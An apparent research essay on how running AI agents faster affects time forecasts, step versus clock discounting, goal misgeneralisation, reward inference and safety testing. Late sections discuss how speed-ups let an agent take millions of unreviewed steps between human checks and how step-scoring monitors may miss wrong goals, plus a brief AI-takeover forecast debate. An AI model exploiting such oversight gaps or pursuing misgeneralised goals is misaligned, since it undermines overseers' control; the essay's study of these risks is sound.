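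| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8-fold |

The three models had the same median forecast even though Sol typically finished in less than half of Fable's time. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, and the factor was much the same on short tasks as on long ones. People tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Sol's pattern could come from a wrong belief about speed, which would multiply every forecast by a constant, or from expecting every task to take three times as many steps as it does.

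A preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows how a model can seem to know its own speed when it is only making a fixed guess. They asked two earlier models to rebuild programs from compiled versions, and both forecast that most programs would take them roughly an hour and a half. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and its forecasts were about four times too long.

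Garikaparthi tested older models on shorter tasks. Over 68 single-answer tasks, the median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Garikaparthi also gave both models six tasks with tools, such as building a web page, and summarises the forecasts as 5 to 10 times off. That range fits GPT-5 on five of the six tasks, which took it about a minute each and where its forecasts were 5.9 to 9.5 times the actual time. On the sixth, writing a set of software tests, its forecast was 26 times the actual time. The range fits GPT-4o less well, since its forecasts were 11 and 15 times the actual time on two tasks that lasted 12 seconds or less, and 0.4 to 2.0 times on four that lasted about ten minutes.

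Runtime is the number of steps a task takes multiplied by the time per step, so a bad forecast can come from misjudging either. One of Garikaparthi's experiments mainly tests how well a model judges the number of steps. When a model compares two tasks that it would do by computing, its speed doesn't affect which is slower, because the task with more steps takes longer at any k. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two of them. Four pairs were nearly tied, but GPT-5 must have been wrong on at least five of the other seven. This suggests that it judged by apparent difficulty and often misjudged how much it would have to write, which knowing its speed would not have corrected.

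Garikaparthi also asked models, just after they finished a task, how long it had taken, without showing them any timestamps. GPT-4o typically answered 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, GPT-5 answered 32 for tasks that had taken 19, and OLMo3-7B, a small model running on a local processor, answered 30 for tasks that had taken 27. The actual times differ more than threefold, but the answers only range from 30 to 42 seconds, so OLMo's accuracy is probably luck. Its forecasts before starting were usually too low, with a median of 0.55 times the actual time.

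### Reading the time from a transcript

A model that can tell how many tokens it has produced can convert that count into seconds if it also knows its speed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, tested whether models connect token counts with time. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. The models' accuracy ranged from 67% to 92% with the text alone, and from 93% to 100% when the prompt included token counts. So the models associate more tokens with more time. But the prompt stated that one model had generated both answers at a constant speed, so this part of the experiment doesn't test whether a model knows its own speed.

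Another part is closer to a speed-up. In the prompt's timestamps, the longer answer took less time, as it would if the model had been running faster when it wrote it. The correct choice is the one based on the timestamps. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with a range for the two models of each kind.

| Models | Timestamps agree with length | Timestamps contradict length | Contradiction, with token counts |
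|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77–81 | 27–48 | 13–16 |
| Large | 94–97 | 74–83 | 40–49 |
| Trained to reason at length | 99 | 98–99 | 94–99 |

The small models applied the rule that longer means slower even when given contrary evidence, and they did worse when given token counts. Such a model could fail to detect its own speed-up even if its logs recorded it. The reasoning models almost never made this mistake.

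Coding agents seem to depend heavily on such records. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each model how long it had spent. With the time cues left in the transcript, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07. Without them, it rose to 5.38, and the errors of Astra and Fable rose to about 2.6. Much of the increase came from science questions, and when those were excluded, the errors were between 1.4 and 2.0. The stripped transcripts also left out the models' private reasoning, which probably makes up most of the work on a science question. The models therefore lost some evidence of how many steps they had taken, as well as how long those steps took.

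### What happens when agents can see the time

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. In one version, the agents learned the total time at the start. In the other, they also saw the seconds remaining at every turn. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, seeing the remaining time raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. When the limit was a number of turns instead, the same model almost always reached a deal, so it was able to negotiate.

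Part of the agents' strategy changed along with their score. They accepted 4.5% of offers instead of 0.6%, though their first offers were worth the same as before and their messages were only slightly shorter. It is less clear that knowing the time caused this, because the agents made even more deals when the countdown was replaced with a warning at each turn that the deadline was approaching and an instruction to act urgently, with no number given.

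The agents had most of the information they needed to track the time themselves. The prompt stated the speaking rate, at which a typical negotiation of 630 words takes about 250 seconds. In a later test, Sehgal and colleagues told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move, without a clock. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Total time stated once | Remaining time shown | Agent told to keep track |
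|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 70 | 56 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2 | 24 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 | 35 | 14 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimates than with the true countdown, so its main problem seems to have been not using information it already had. GPT-5-mini improved when given the countdown but not when it made its own estimates. A fast agent could likewise fail because it doesn't know its speed, or because it knows its speed but doesn't use it when planning.

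Some models adjust their reasoning as a visible deadline approaches. Wang and colleagues built a game in which a model crosses a grid to find a bomb before it explodes, and each token of reasoning uses up some of the countdown. Two of the four models they tested reasoned more briefly as the time ran down. A third was brief throughout. The fourth cut its reasoning after the first move, but it also did this when there was no bomb and no time limit.

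An agent with a clock can finish on time without forecasting how long its work will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked their three models to work on each task for a set period, with access to a clock. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, Sol 39% and Fable 4%. Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, whereas its forecasts had been off by a factor of 2.9. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times longer. Fable often reasoned first and looked at the clock later. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it once reasoned for ten minutes before checking the time, said it was checking in order to keep to the 75 seconds, and didn't answer until 15 minutes had passed.

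An agent can run for the requested time without using it well. In 158 of Astra's runs with readable transcripts, it rechecked earlier work in 74 and slept in 14 after it appeared to have finished. Astra scored higher with the longest requested time than with the shortest on only 23% of tasks, though on many of the others there may have been nothing left to improve.

### Changing the delay and training with a timer

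*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied relative speed by changing how long the world takes to respond. The study added a delay of zero or about 2, 10 or 50 seconds to each action in four text adventure games, including *Zork*. A longer delay has the same effect as a faster model if the time limit grows in proportion. Six versions of the language model Qwen3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, played the games on the same hardware.

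With no delay, the smaller models had time for more moves. In a game called *Detective*, the 8-billion-parameter model beat both larger ones when the time limit was between 50 and 120 seconds. With a delay of 50 seconds, all the models made about the same number of moves, and the largest did best in all four games because its moves were better. This agrees with the example of the robot that throws a ball into a bin, which should think more about each throw as its processor gets faster. An owner can use these scores, like those from the games on paused and live clocks, to choose a model for each speed, but they don't show that any model played differently when the delay changed.

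Ma and colleagues then tried to train Qwen3-8B to make this adjustment. They first trained it on examples of problems solved under time limits, with a timer it could consult. Next they used reinforcement learning, in which a late answer earned no reward. During this stage they multiplied the model's generation time by a factor before reporting it, to imitate faster and slower devices. A model that relied on a fixed estimate of its speed would have run late on the slower simulated devices, so the training encouraged it to use the timer.

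The table gives the percentage of problems each version finished in three quarters of the usual time. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| After the timed examples | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| After further training without time limits | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
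| After further training with time limits | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the timed examples, and training without time limits undid much of it. The fully trained model reasoned for longer when the limit was longer, while the original Qwen3 models hardly changed. Nothing happens outside the model on these problems, so doubling the limit is equivalent to doubling k, and the trained model had therefore learned to use extra speed to reason more. However, the training gave a larger reward to correct answers that used more of the time allowed, so the model may have learned to fill the time rather than to judge how much thought a problem needs.

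The other models' results show that giving an agent a timer is not enough. Under the same shortened time limits, GPT-5.1 checked the timer on only 8% of the GPQA and MATH problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked it on every problem but finished only a third of the AIME problems in time.

### Human durations and other explanations

The most common explanation for the long forecasts is that models learned them from people. Training text contains many statements about how long tasks take humans and few about how long they take a particular model on particular hardware. Garikaparthi argues for this explanation, and GPT-5's forecasts of several minutes for one-minute tasks fit it well.

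Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested the idea in 4,100 short sessions by changing whose time the question asked about. Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long, while minor wording changes moved the estimates by about 10%. So the models don't simply repeat human durations, though they may start from them and adjust too little. Both models' estimates for themselves were no shorter than for a person on short tasks, but about a tenth as long on long ones. In the same set of preliminary studies, the forecasts were furthest from the actual times on the shorter tasks, as one would expect if the models had used human times for those tasks without adjusting them.

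Missing clock access explains the poor estimates after a run better than the poor forecasts before it, because a clock helps with forecasts only once the agent has timed some of its own work. Even one timed example may help a lot. When Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on a single task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. The tasks before and after were different, which may explain part of the drop, and individual forecasts were still two to four times too long.

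Neither explanation accounts for GPT-5's failure to tell which of two tasks would take longer. OLMo's underestimates are also evidence against a simple version of the human-durations theory, unless its hardware was so slow that it took longer than a human would. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models may also learn typical durations from timestamped logs in their training data, or make assumptions about how fast they generate text, but acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. Assumptions about generation speed could easily be based on slower hardware. I suspect that relying on human durations explains much of the error on short tasks, and that misjudging the number of steps explains much of the rest.

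A better test would run one model at two speeds on tasks with known human completion times and ask for each forecast in both tokens and minutes. The model would forecast once without information about its speed and once after seeing a timed sample of its own output. If it relies on human durations, its forecasts in minutes should track human times, even among tasks that take the model equally long, and the sample should make little difference. If it lacks only information about its speed, its token forecasts should be about right, and the sample should correct its forecasts in minutes at both speeds. If it misjudges the number of steps, its token forecasts should be wrong too, and the sample won't correct them. Providers' faster modes already allow a modest version of this test, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko propose testing whether agents forecast better when given their generation speed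 or run on much faster hardware.

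## A change in behaviour or a change in circumstances

Speed can change an agent's choices even when the agent knows exactly how fast it is running. A step discounter that would wait for 150 tomorrow at its original speed takes 100 today at k = 10, although its owner has changed only the processor. Whether its behaviour has changed depends on what "behaviour" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

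### Three senses of behaviour

Suppose a kitchen robot takes ten steps a second and makes toast by waiting 1,800 steps, or three minutes, before lifting the bread out. If it runs ten times faster (k = 10), the 1,800 steps take only 18 seconds, and it lifts the bread out warm but not toasted.

The robot's behaviour can mean its *map from inputs to outputs*, or what it would do after each possible series of observations. This map hasn't changed, since the robot still lifts the bread at step 1,800. Behaviour can also mean the *course of events* the robot produces, which has changed, because nobody gets toast. Or it can mean the robot's *ranking of outcomes by date*. Someone judging the robot only by its choices might conclude that it now prefers warm bread in 18 seconds to toast in three minutes.

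The table shows how a speed-up affects three agents. One keeps its old policy, and the two discounters recompute their best policies for the new speed.

| | Fixed policy | Clock discounter | Step discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from inputs to outputs | Same | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| Course of events | Usually changes | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| Ranking of outcomes by date | Changes if the policy counts steps | Same | Changes |

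The top row doesn't count the agent's speed as an input. A planner that reads its own speed and computes the best plan from it runs the same program at every speed. If speed counts as an input, the planner's map from inputs to plans has always contained one plan for k = 1 and another for k = 10, so the map hasn't changed. Two people can therefore agree on everything a planner will do and still disagree about whether its behaviour has changed, because only one of them counts speed as an input.

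### The argument that only circumstances change

One view is that a speed-up never changes what an agent wants. The argument goes:

1. The agent's code is the same after the speed-up.
2. Running the agent k times faster is equivalent to making its world k times slower.
3. Nobody says that an agent's goals change when its world slows down.
4. So a speed-up changes the agent's circumstances, not its goals.

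People's decisions can change even when their preferences don't. For example, someone who orders oranges by air may stop when the supplier switches to ships, though they like oranges as much as before. Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that people's best decision rules change with their circumstances, so their past decisions can't by themselves show how they will respond to a new government policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, conclude from this that a forecaster may need to know the actual rewards behind people's decisions.

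Running the agent faster leaves its code the same, but this preserves only the discount per step, not the discount per second. At ten steps a second, a line that sets γ to 0.99 gives both a discount per step and a discount per tenth of a second, and the programmer may have meant either. If the agent is still learning, its policy won't stay the same for long, because the same learning rule can lead to different policies at different speeds.

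Describing an agent as faster is equivalent to describing its world as slower, because the two descriptions differ only in their units of time. The choice of units determines which agent seems to have changed. The table shows this for two agents that both discount at 0.1 per day before the speed-up.

| | Discount rate per subjective day | Discount rate per calendar day |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent at k = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
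| Step discounter at k = 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Clock discounter at k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

In subjective days, the step discounter is unchanged and the clock discounter has become ten times more patient. In calendar days, the clock discounter is unchanged and the step discounter has become ten times more impatient. We can say that neither agent's goals have changed only if we describe the two agents in different units. The equivalence lets us translate between the two descriptions, but it gives no reason to prefer either one.

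The claim about slower worlds relies on examples in which the calendar runs at its usual pace. The oranges take a month to arrive, but a month feels as long as usual to the buyer. In the equivalence, the calendar slows down too, so Tuesday comes ten of the agent's days after Monday. Ordinary ways of talking about goals weren't meant for this case, and they don't settle whether an agent that stops waiting for Tuesday has changed its mind.

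### People who care about dates

The circumstances-only argument also leaves out everyone who has to deal with the agent. Suppose the agent operates a pump. It can run the pump hard for a gain of 100 today or gently for a gain of 150 tomorrow, and the owner wants the 150. The agent runs the pump gently at its original speed, but at k = 10 a step discounter runs it hard.

The owner has good reason to say that the agent's preferences have changed. When it chooses between rewards from outside events, it now acts like a slow agent that discounts each day of delay by 63%, whereas before it discounted by 9.5%. A business partner has the same problem, since a step discounter that reliably cooperated at its original speed may start to defect once k passes a threshold. Both the owner and the partner plan by the calendar, and in calendar time the agent has become less patient.

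A defender can reply that the agent's preferences have not changed. At its original speed, it would also have refused to wait ten days for 150, and the owner could have found this out by asking. The change in speed is like a change in the exchange rate. If a traveller will pay at most 100 dollars for a hotel room and the dollar falls, the hotel has to lower its price in euros to keep the traveller's business, even though the traveller's limit in dollars is the same.

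The reply also covers strange cases. In an online discussion of goal-directed AI, one participant asked about an agent that cared only about the next hundred-millionth of a second. Another answered that it would still seem rational, with odd preferences, and that people probably wouldn't build a superintelligent AI like that because their own preferences aren't so short-sighted. But a speed-up could produce such an agent by accident. If a step discounter with a horizon of 100 steps, or 10 seconds, ran a billion times faster, its horizon would still be 100 steps, but those steps would take only a hundred-millionth of a second.

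Both sides of this dispute predict the same choices at every speed, so watching the agent can't show which side is right. They disagree about whether two goals are the same when they lead to the same trade-offs per step or the same trade-offs per day. The agent's purpose sometimes settles this. If the owner built it to earn money by certain dates, trade-offs per day matter, and the speed-up shows that the agent never quite had the owner's goal. If the agent has no such purpose, there may be no fact about which side is right. Either way, the owner of the pump needs a new agent or a new discount factor.

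### Whether fast minds rescale history

The same question comes up for whole societies. In another online discussion, one participant put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%. A critic replied that 50 years was a strange unit, because once minds run much faster, 50 calendar years might contain as much history as several thousand years did in the past.

If so, the consequences for people at ordinary speed would be severe. Suppose a society has a war or revolution every 50 years on average. If everything in it ran 1,000 times faster, it would have 20 per calendar year, and someone at ordinary speed would see 1,600 by age 80.

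The forecaster answered that wars did not seem to have become more frequent as economies grew, so calendar time might be the better measure. The critic objected that economic growth had never made anyone think ten times faster. The forecaster argued that the speed of thought matters less than how often people make good decisions. A society that thought 100 times faster than ours, but in which each person made only one decision a century, would probably have fewer wars. People had also made more decisions in total as populations grew, apparently without causing more wars.

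The critic doubted that this history was a good guide. A larger population doesn't make major strategic decisions much faster, because meetings take about as long as they always have. There have also been too few wars to measure a modest effect. The critic expected a thousandfold increase in the speed of thought to be much more like speeding up time.

The forecaster was right that thinking doesn't affect events until someone acts on it, but fast agents usually have a reason to act sooner. In the example of the underpriced share, an agent at k = 100 should act after 0.46 seconds instead of 6.9, so it makes decisions 15 times as often. That is a large increase, but much less than 100 times. The critic's picture of time speeding up therefore probably overstates the effect, while the evidence from past growth probably understates it.

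A complete rescaling also requires everything that leads to wars, including factories, transport and harvests, to speed up. If only part of it does, the rate of wars changes with speed in the same way as the discount rate of an agent that discounts partly by the clock and partly by steps. Suppose 1% of the causes speed up with the minds and the rest do not. At k = 1,000, a war or revolution comes every four and a half years instead of every 50. The forecaster expected the AI systems making the most important economic decisions to run at no more than about 100 times human speed, because their owners would accept slower answers to get better ones. At that speed, the rate would only double.

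### Steps and seconds in training

You can't tell how an agent discounts from its behaviour in training if all the training took place at one speed. Suppose a second kitchen robot learns to lift the bread out when the kitchen clock shows that three minutes have passed. It and the robot that counts 1,800 steps both make perfect toast in every session, so training rewards them equally.

An agent that discounts rewards per step and one that discounts them by clock time can give every reward the same weight as long as the speed stays fixed, so further training at that speed can't distinguish them.

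Small variations in speed do little to distinguish a clock discounter from a step discounter. If the processor runs 1% faster than usual, the clock discounter still values 150 in a day at 135.73, while the step discounter values it at 135.59. They choose differently only if the sooner reward lies between those two amounts. At double speed (k = 2), the step discounter's value falls to 122.8, so the range in which they choose differently is about 95 times as wide.

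A closely related problem is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that earns high reward in training but leads it to pursue something else in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses the definition from Langosco and colleagues (2022), in which the agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal", where "out-of-distribution" means in situations unlike those in training.

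*Institutional AI* (2026) describes the best-known early experiments. In the platform game *CoinRun*, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents skilfully avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In another game, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them. The language model Gopher learned to ask for missing values before evaluating an expression, and it still asked questions when no values were missing.

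Steps and seconds are correlated in training, just as the coin and the right-hand end of the level were in *CoinRun*. But an agent that discounts by steps has not always learned the wrong goal. If the training objective multiplies rewards by γ at every step, the agent has learned what its designer wrote. The error in that case is in the specification, which gives a different discount per second on machines that run at different speeds. The robot that counts to 1,800 is closer to the *CoinRun* agents, because it learned to count when its designer wanted toast.

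More recently, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined what agents do when training leaves their goals open. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Each object had a shape and a colour, and most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. They then put two objects in each maze, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one each agent reached first. The choices were far from random, even though training had placed no direct constraint on them. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had set aside for checking.

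Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour, and agents continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second. If steps and seconds work similarly, an agent trained at one speed will probably follow one of them, or a stable mixture of both, fairly consistently at a new speed. Training at a second speed might not completely remove a habit of counting steps. This is only an analogy, because the mazes waited for the agents to move and the experiments did not vary speed.

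One remedy is to train agents in situations where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these "proxy-distinguishing situations". The paper reports that goal misgeneralisation is less of a problem when training selects situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. Varying the agent's speed during training would separate steps from seconds in this way. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they trained their model on simulated faster and slower devices.

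How the trainer chooses the speeds also matters. Suppose a trainer always picks the speed at which the agent scores lowest. An agent that thinks for 69 steps about an underpriced share scores lowest on the slowest machine, where even the best policy earns very little. The trainer would keep returning to that speed, and steps and seconds would again rise together. A trainer that instead looked for the largest gap between what the agent earns and what the best policy earns would choose the faster machine, where the agent has more to learn. At k = 0.1, the agent earns almost nothing, but the best policy earns only 0.04. At k = 100, the agent earns 0.50 and the best policy earns 0.95.

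### What a second speed reveals about an agent's rewards

The opposite approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, starts with a finished agent and infers its rewards from its choices. Cao and colleagues study agents that choose better actions more often but still take every action some of the time. They prove that observing such an agent in one environment, with one discount factor, never fully determines its rewards.

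It is hard to separate an action's immediate reward from the later rewards it leads to. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 picks actions X and Y equally often. X may lead to a reward of 10 at the next step, which is worth 9 now, while Y gives 9 immediately. But both could also give 9 immediately, and the agent would make the same choices.

For the general case, let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let α measure how random its choices are. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues show that exactly one reward function makes v the true long-run value of each state and also explains the agent's choices:

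reward(s, a) = α·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(expected v of the next state)

Since v can be anything, infinitely many reward functions fit the same choices. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the choices provide only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom.

A second discount factor can remove nearly all of this freedom. With γ = 0.5, the delayed payment from X is worth 5 and the immediate payment from Y is still worth 9, so an agent with α = 1 picks Y about 98% of the time. If instead both actions pay 9 immediately, it still picks each half the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent with the same rewards under two discount factors, or in two environments that respond differently to its actions, is enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided the actions differ enough in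 their effects.

Speeding up the agent can provide the second observation. The effect from one step to the next depends on the agent and on whether the world pauses until the agent acts.

| | Step discounter | Clock discounter |
|---|---|---|
| World waits for the agent | Nothing | Discount factor per step |
| World keeps moving | How far the world moves per step | Both |

In untimed chess, for example, we learn nothing new about a step discounter's rewards by speeding it up. Speeding up a clock discounter changes only its discount factor per step. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separately treats this second kind of case, where two agents act in the same environment and differ only in how they discount.

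The theorem by Cao and colleagues assumes that the observer already knows both discount factors. After a speed-up, the discount factor per step is γ for a step discounter and γ^(1/k) for a clock discounter, and the observer wants to find out which applies. The observer can test each one by checking whether any reward function explains the choices at both speeds. With three or more actions there are more equations than unknowns, so if the guess is wrong, usually no reward function will fit.

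This check requires an agent that has adapted fully to the new speed, because a policy that stays fixed after a speed-up may not be optimal for any plausible reward. The observer also has to know whether rewards arrive once, at each step or at a steady rate per second. Small errors in measuring the agent's choices can also have large effects, especially when k is close to 1, because the two situations are then nearly the same.

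Choosing the speeds carefully can reduce the amount of testing. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if an observer can choose any environment, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Something similar can work for speed, as in the choice between 100 now and 150 in a day. An agent switches to the 100 at k = 4.05 if all its discounting runs by steps, at 7.1 if half does and at 31.5 if a tenth does, and it never switches if none does. A tester who knows that the agent is one of these four can identify it with two tests, the first at k = 10 and the second at k = 5 if the agent took the 100 or k = 50 if it waited.

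### Safety tests at a different speed

Some safety test results still apply when a model runs at a different speed. A model with a fixed policy that receives the same prompt and doesn't consult a clock gives the same answer on faster hardware, apart from any randomness in how it chooses words. A test of whether it will explain how to make a weapon is therefore still informative after a speed-up. Tests of patience, cooperation or behaviour in a changing environment are less informative at a new speed, because the agent may see different things, have different opportunities or weigh dates differently.

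If an exponential discounter waits in the 100-or-150 test at k = 10, it would also wait at every lower speed, because its discount rate per calendar day never falls as k increases. It might not wait at higher speeds. Other agents may pass at one speed and still fail at a lower one. The hyperbolic discounter that measures delay in its own steps reversed its plan only when k was between 0.875 and 7, so tests at 0.5 and 10 would both have missed the reversal.

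The distinction between steps and seconds also matters when counting failures. Suppose an agent that takes ten steps a second runs for a day, or 864,000 steps, without failing. If every step carries the same independent risk, the tester can be 95% confident that the risk is no more than about 3 in 864,000. At k = 100, the agent takes 86.4 million steps a day, so the test is consistent with up to about 300 failures a day. But if failures come from unusual customer requests, which are no more frequent than before, the limit is still about three a day. A test at one speed can't show which is true. To cover as many steps as one day at k = 100, the tester would have to run the original agent for 100 days.

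The agent can also do more before anyone notices a problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even a small difference between the intended and learned goals can affect many later actions before someone detects it. If a person reviews the agent's work every hour, it takes 36,000 steps between reviews at its original speed and 3.6 million at k = 100. Automatic checks could keep pace, but the evidence for programs that score each step of a model's reasoning comes mainly from mathematics, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that this doesn't show they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long series of actions.

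A tester without faster hardware can slow down a simulated world instead, but must also slow that world's calendar. To imitate k = 10, suppose one simulated day takes ten real days. If the agent discounts by the simulated calendar, it waits for the 150, as a clock discounter would on fast hardware. If it discounts by the real calendar, it faces a ten-day wait and takes the 100, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it is a step discounter.

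An agent can also seem impatient because it has lost track of time. Suppose a clock discounter estimates the date by counting its steps and doesn't know that it now runs ten times faster. After 2.4 hours it believes a day has passed, decides that the 150 isn't coming and takes the 100. The tester can check for this by repeating the choice with a clock in view. If the agent now waits, it had misjudged the time. If it still takes the 100, it may discount by steps, or it may have other work to do.
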